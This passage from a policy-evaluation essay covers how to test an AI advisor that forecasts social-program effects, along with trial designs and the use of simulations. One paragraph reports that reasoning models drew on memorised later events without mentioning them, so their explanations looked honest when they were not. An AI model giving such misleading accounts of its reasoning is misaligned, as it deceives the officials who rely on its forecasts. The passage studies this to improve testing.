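Results for a newer model in the same paper show why the choice of outcome matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated people who had read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed what real people intended to do. The model matched that result, but a forecast of no effect would have too. However, the message raised real people's estimates of how much others support climate action by 0.351 SD, and the simulated people's by only 0.065 SD. Shao and colleagues singled out this outcome after seeing the results, but the gap is large. A test of harm detection should include precise trials that found sizable losses, because a forecast of no effect clearly fails only on these.

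### A protocol for testing the advisor

The most reliable test uses sealed forecasts. The agency selects trials from public registries before anyone knows their results, and lists the outcomes on which a loss would count as harm. For each trial, the advisor gives the expected effect, an 80% interval and the probability of a loss larger than a fixed size. An outside body stores the forecasts with the model's version, the prompts and the scoring rules. When the results come out, people who have not seen the forecasts match each result to its question.

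Matching questions to reported results takes far more work than forecasting. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and 1,459 of those passed the later checks. An agency can save effort by asking about a few important outcomes per trial and getting the research teams to agree to report them in a standard form.

Sealed forecasts take years to score, and by then the agency may be using a different model. Testing a model on past events is faster, but telling it to ignore everything it learned after a certain date does not fully remove the advantage of having read about them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with more than 470 forecasting questions. It closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between events the models could have read about and events they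 could not. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204 on the same questions, although the two models did about equally well on events neither could have known about.

Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. The reasoning models in that study almost never mentioned later events, yet they benefited more from knowing about them than the other models did. An advisor's explanation of a forecast can therefore look honest even when the forecast comes from memory.

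Registry entries can also reveal results. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) audited four models' predictions of whether 675 cancer trials would be completed. For a trial that stopped early, the registry shows how many patients had enrolled by then, which reveals that the trial was not completed. The models could also give the exact registry numbers of 43% to 69% of the trials from descriptions of their designs. An agency should therefore give the advisor the registry entry as it stood before the trial began and ask whether it can identify the study, though identifying a trial does not prove that the advisor can recall its result.

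*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated training cutoff, and suggests its release date as a safer limit. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, leaves out any question that was open before the model's cutoff. This rule would leave very little to test if it were applied to trials that last several years.

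Web search can also expose an advisor to the results it is being tested on. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked about 390 forecasting questions and found that date filters on Google and DuckDuckGo often let through later information, which made forecasts look much better than they were. An agency whose advisor uses search should therefore run two tests. In the first, the advisor predicts results that came out after the model's release, with search turned off, which gives the agency an early answer. In the second, the complete system, including search, makes sealed forecasts, and the agency continues this test as new versions replace old ones.

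Some checks need no trial results and take only a day. The agency can ask how likely a program is to reduce reoffending and, in a separate session, how likely it is to increase it. The two answers and the chance of no change should add up to 100%. If the total is 130%, the advisor's answers are shifting toward whatever outcome each question mentions. The agency can also present the same facts in a supporter's briefing and in an opponent's. If the stated risk of harm is 5% after one and 25% after the other, the tone of the briefing is affecting the answer too much. When the advisor compares two programs, the agency should present them in both orders, because Lowe and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini slightly favored whichever option came first.

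Changing the context is a harder test. The forecast for a pre-K program should probably change if the children would otherwise be in good childcare centers rather than at home, but not if only the name of the town is different. Invented changes like these can expose careless forecasts, but the correct forecasts aren't known. To measure accuracy, the agency needs pairs of real trials that tested a similar program in different places, and the advisor must make its forecasts before either result is known.

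The agency should compare the advisor with people and simple rules on the same trials. One such rule is to flag the types of program that have done harm before, such as boot camps, and clear everything else. An advisor that only repeats this rule may catch many harmful programs but adds nothing. The comparison is fair only if each issues the same number of warnings, since anyone can catch more harmful programs by flagging more programs.

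For the human forecasts, the agency can use the average forecast of a group of researchers who have not seen the advisor's answers. Experts alone would be a weak standard. In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 86 teams predicted monthly social trends for a year and on average did no better than simple statistical models, such as historical averages. Predicting program effects is a different task, but the result is a good reason to compare the advisor with simple models as well as experts.

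The agency should decide what it will do with the results before they arrive. If the advisor catches clearly more harm than the simple rule and the researchers, officials can use it to choose which programs to test first. If it only matches them, it may still help officials find studies, but its reassurances should not influence whether a program goes ahead.

### Testing one recommendation

Even an advisor that passes all these checks will recommend some harmful programs, so officials also need to test the programs themselves. A pilot without a comparison group can show that families don't turn up or that staff don't follow the plan, but it can't show the program's effect and is weak evidence of safety. If none of 60 participants has a serious accident, the true rate of accidents could still be about 5%.

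A small randomized pilot detects only large effects. Michigan's trial of prison tours detected harm with only about 60 boys because the gap in reoffending was 26 percentage points. With 100 children in each group, the standard error of the difference in average test scores is about 0.14 standard deviations (SD), so the pilot would usually fail to detect a loss of 0.10 SD.

A randomized staged rollout addresses many of the reasons officials often give for why they can't randomize. These include time pressure, administrative complexity and the feeling that it is unfair to deny anyone a program (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026). Suppose a state wants a program in 60 school districts but can start only 20 a year. A lottery decides the order, and the districts still waiting serve as the comparison group. Every district eventually gets the program, and the lottery does not slow the expansion.

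Officials can compare each year's new districts with those still waiting, which helps show whether the program gets worse as it expands and has to hire less experienced staff. But by the third year, no districts are still waiting. If people can join at any age, officials can then compare only those who had the program for longer with those who had it for less time. Pre-K is different because children who turned five before their district joined never attend. Researchers can follow them for years alongside children of the same age who did attend, so a staged rollout could reveal losses that appear only in third or sixth grade.

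The main disadvantage of assigning whole schools is lower precision, because pupils in the same school have similar results. Suppose a rollout covers 40 schools with 100 pupils each, and differences between schools account for 10% of the variation in scores. Those 4,000 pupils give about as much information as 370 assigned individually. A lottery among individual applicants is therefore better where a program has more applicants than places.

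A rollout also needs a stopping rule, set in advance, that specifies which outcomes to track, how large a loss would halt the expansion, and who decides. Suppose 60% of jobseekers normally find work, and officials will pause a training program if its participants' employment rate is at least 6 percentage points below the comparison group's. With 500 people in each group, officials would have about a 90% chance of pausing a program that truly lowers employment by 10 points, but only a 17% chance if the true loss is 3 points. If the program has no effect, they would still have about a 3% chance of pausing it.

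Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If officials check five times, using the usual threshold each time, a program with no effect has about a 7% chance of seeming harmful at some point, instead of 2.5%. They can require stronger evidence at the early checks, but they should require less evidence to pause a program than to expand it, because a pause is easier to reverse than some injuries to participants.

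No stopping rule can detect harm that has not happened yet. The early results of Tennessee's pre-K program were favorable, and a rule based on them would have encouraged the state to expand it. Officials should therefore keep the list of who won the lottery, arrange access to school, employment or court records at the start, and set aside money for later follow-up. How much follow-up they need depends on the type of program. Early results are a much better guide in job training than they were in pre-K. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026), a study of tax records, reports that job training's effects on earnings after two years correlate at 0.71 with its effects over the following eight.

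### Using predictions to sharpen a trial

AI predictions can make a trial more precise without replacing any of the people in it. Before the program starts, a model predicts each participant's outcome from what researchers already know about that person. The researchers then compare how far the two groups' outcomes fall above or below the predictions. This reduces the noise that differences between people add to the estimate of the program's effect. If the predictions explain a third of the otherwise unexplained variation in outcomes, a trial with 1,000 people is as precise as one with 1,500 that doesn't use them.

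Bad predictions do not bias the result, because random assignment makes them equally bad in both groups on average. Lowe and colleagues use a method that estimates from the trial's own data how much weight to give the predictions, so useless ones get little weight. To get more varied predictions than "nobody will reoffend", they showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of people, asked which person was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often the model chose each one.

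Lowe and colleagues tested the method on three existing studies. In an experiment on whether free access to scientific papers increases citations, the model read the papers' abstracts, and the gain for one journal was equivalent to adding nearly 50% more papers. In a trial of an algebra curriculum with about 19,000 students, the gain was only 3%, because an earlier test already predicted the students' scores well. In the study of people arrested on drug charges, there was no gain. Social programs are usually more like the last two studies, unless caseworkers' notes or other texts contain information that the usual records lack.

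*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* extends the idea to trials that have predictions for all participants but measure the outcome for only some of them. This could save money when follow-up interviews are expensive.

The safeguard fails if the model had access to the outcomes. Its predictions might then reflect who received the program, and adjusting for them could remove part of the program's real effect, even if that effect is harmful. Researchers can prevent this by making and storing the predictions before the lottery. They should also publish the unadjusted result, so that others can see how much difference the adjustment made.

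### When officials can't randomize

When a program already serves everyone who applies, or the law entitles people to it, officials have to compare participants with people who did not take part. This method made pre-K look better than it may be. Chetty and colleagues show that, with enough data, it can work much better than it used to, at least for job training.

The study used US tax records covering 327 million adults. A machine-learning model used each trainee's earlier earnings, industry, age, family and neighborhood to predict what they would have earned without the program. The estimated effect is the trainees' actual earnings minus this prediction. The study calls the predicted counterpart a "digital twin", but it is a statistical estimate and doesn't involve language models answering surveys.

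The researchers then checked the method against 37 randomized trials of training and employment programs. Its estimates of the effect on yearly earnings had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the trials. The typical error was $2,073 for the new method and $2,126 for the trials. For Year Up United, which combines classes with an internship for young adults, the method's estimate of the gain was $10,116 a year, and the trial's was $9,627.

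The method is much better at finding excellent programs than at finding harmful ones. Its margin of error is ±$4,063, while the worst of the 37 trials found a loss of $1,188. If the method estimated a loss of that size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $5,300 to a gain of about $2,900. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, which combines 56 randomized US studies, estimates that an offer of training raises earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average, so the method cannot distinguish many modestly helpful programs from harmful ones.

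A single trial of average size would not do better, but officials can enlarge a trial or combine several. More participants would help the new method only up to a point, because people who choose training differ from others in ways that tax records don't show. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the resulting bias is typically $1,717, which alone produces a margin of error of about $3,400. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. When they left out programs that moved people from welfare to work or subsidized their jobs, the estimated bias fell to zero. The method may therefore be least reliable for disadvantaged groups, for whom officials have most reason to worry about harm.

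The new method has a clear advantage over an old trial when effects change over time or between places. The estimated gain from Year Up United rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. In one city it more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it did not change. For a site where the true effect is one standard deviation above the average, the old trial would typically be wrong by $7,050, more than three times the new method's error. This supports Pritchett and Sandefur's argument for local evidence, and researchers have now also used trials to measure how wrong that evidence tends to be.

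The method depends on good records of people's lives before the program. Without work histories, the typical error from bias rose above $10,000. Four-year-olds have no comparable history, so we can't assume the method would work for pre-K. Chetty and colleagues say that using it in another field requires trials in that field, and they call it a complement to randomized experiments.

The Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* describes plans to apply the method to more training providers and to work with several state governments. It describes the estimates as being as reliable as those from randomized trials. That is fair for average error in programs like those in the test, but not for detecting harm. Chetty leads an organization that invests in training programs using these methods, so a check by an independent team would be valuable.

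An agency could score an AI advisor against thousands of such estimates instead of waiting for trials. This could show whether the advisor recognizes the best training programs, but it would be a poor test of whether it recognizes harmful ones, because the estimates often don't show which programs are harmful.

### Preconditions and the cost of delay

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) would require more than accuracy before officials use simulated people in important decisions. It proposes that officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations without clear accountability. In practice, the people affected would help choose the scenarios and outcomes. Someone other than the agency that ordered the simulation would validate it,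 and the official record would name who made each important choice. People would also have a formal way to contest the results.

One of their reasons is that even an accurate simulation can do damage. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or more effective deportations. Another reason is that a doubtful result may gain authority once it enters an official document, because later models and decisions build on it. They also argue that people may know from experience that a model's assumptions are wrong when technical reviewers miss it. Parents in Tennessee, for example, could have explained where their children would be if they were not in pre-K.

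Luo and colleagues want developers to validate simulations against what communities report, and to treat any disagreement as a failure of the model. This part of their proposal would work badly for harmful programs. Most of the men who answered McCord's questionnaire said that their counselors had helped them, so a simulation that correctly predicted no benefit, or harm, would have failed this check. People who live with a program are a better source on how they experience it and which outcomes matter to them than on whether it works.

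Meeting the preconditions also takes time. Suppose a city delays a 10,000-place training program by a year. By Anthropic's average, the people who would have enrolled lose about $10 million in earnings for each year that the gains would have lasted. But each place costs about $13,000, so the city also postpones about $130 million in spending. The net loss is therefore much smaller, and the delay could even save money. For a cheap program that works, such as text-message reminders, the net loss from a delay is nearly the whole benefit.

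Strict rules for simulations could also backfire if officials went back to relying on intuition, which they can use without meeting any preconditions. Luo and colleagues offer no evidence on how their rules would affect decisions. But the proposal's accountability measures require little time or money. Recording who ordered a simulation and what it left out takes hours, and several agencies could share the cost of one independent test of an advisor.

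Participation is slower, so it makes sense to require more of it when a program is compulsory, hard to reverse or aimed at people with little power to refuse it. An agency that uses simulated readers to choose between two versions of a reminder letter needs very little participation. An agency that wants to send teenagers on prison visits because simulated teenagers responded well should meet all the conditions and also run a trial. In an emergency, officials could start a voluntary program in a few randomly chosen places and consult the people affected before extending it to the rest.
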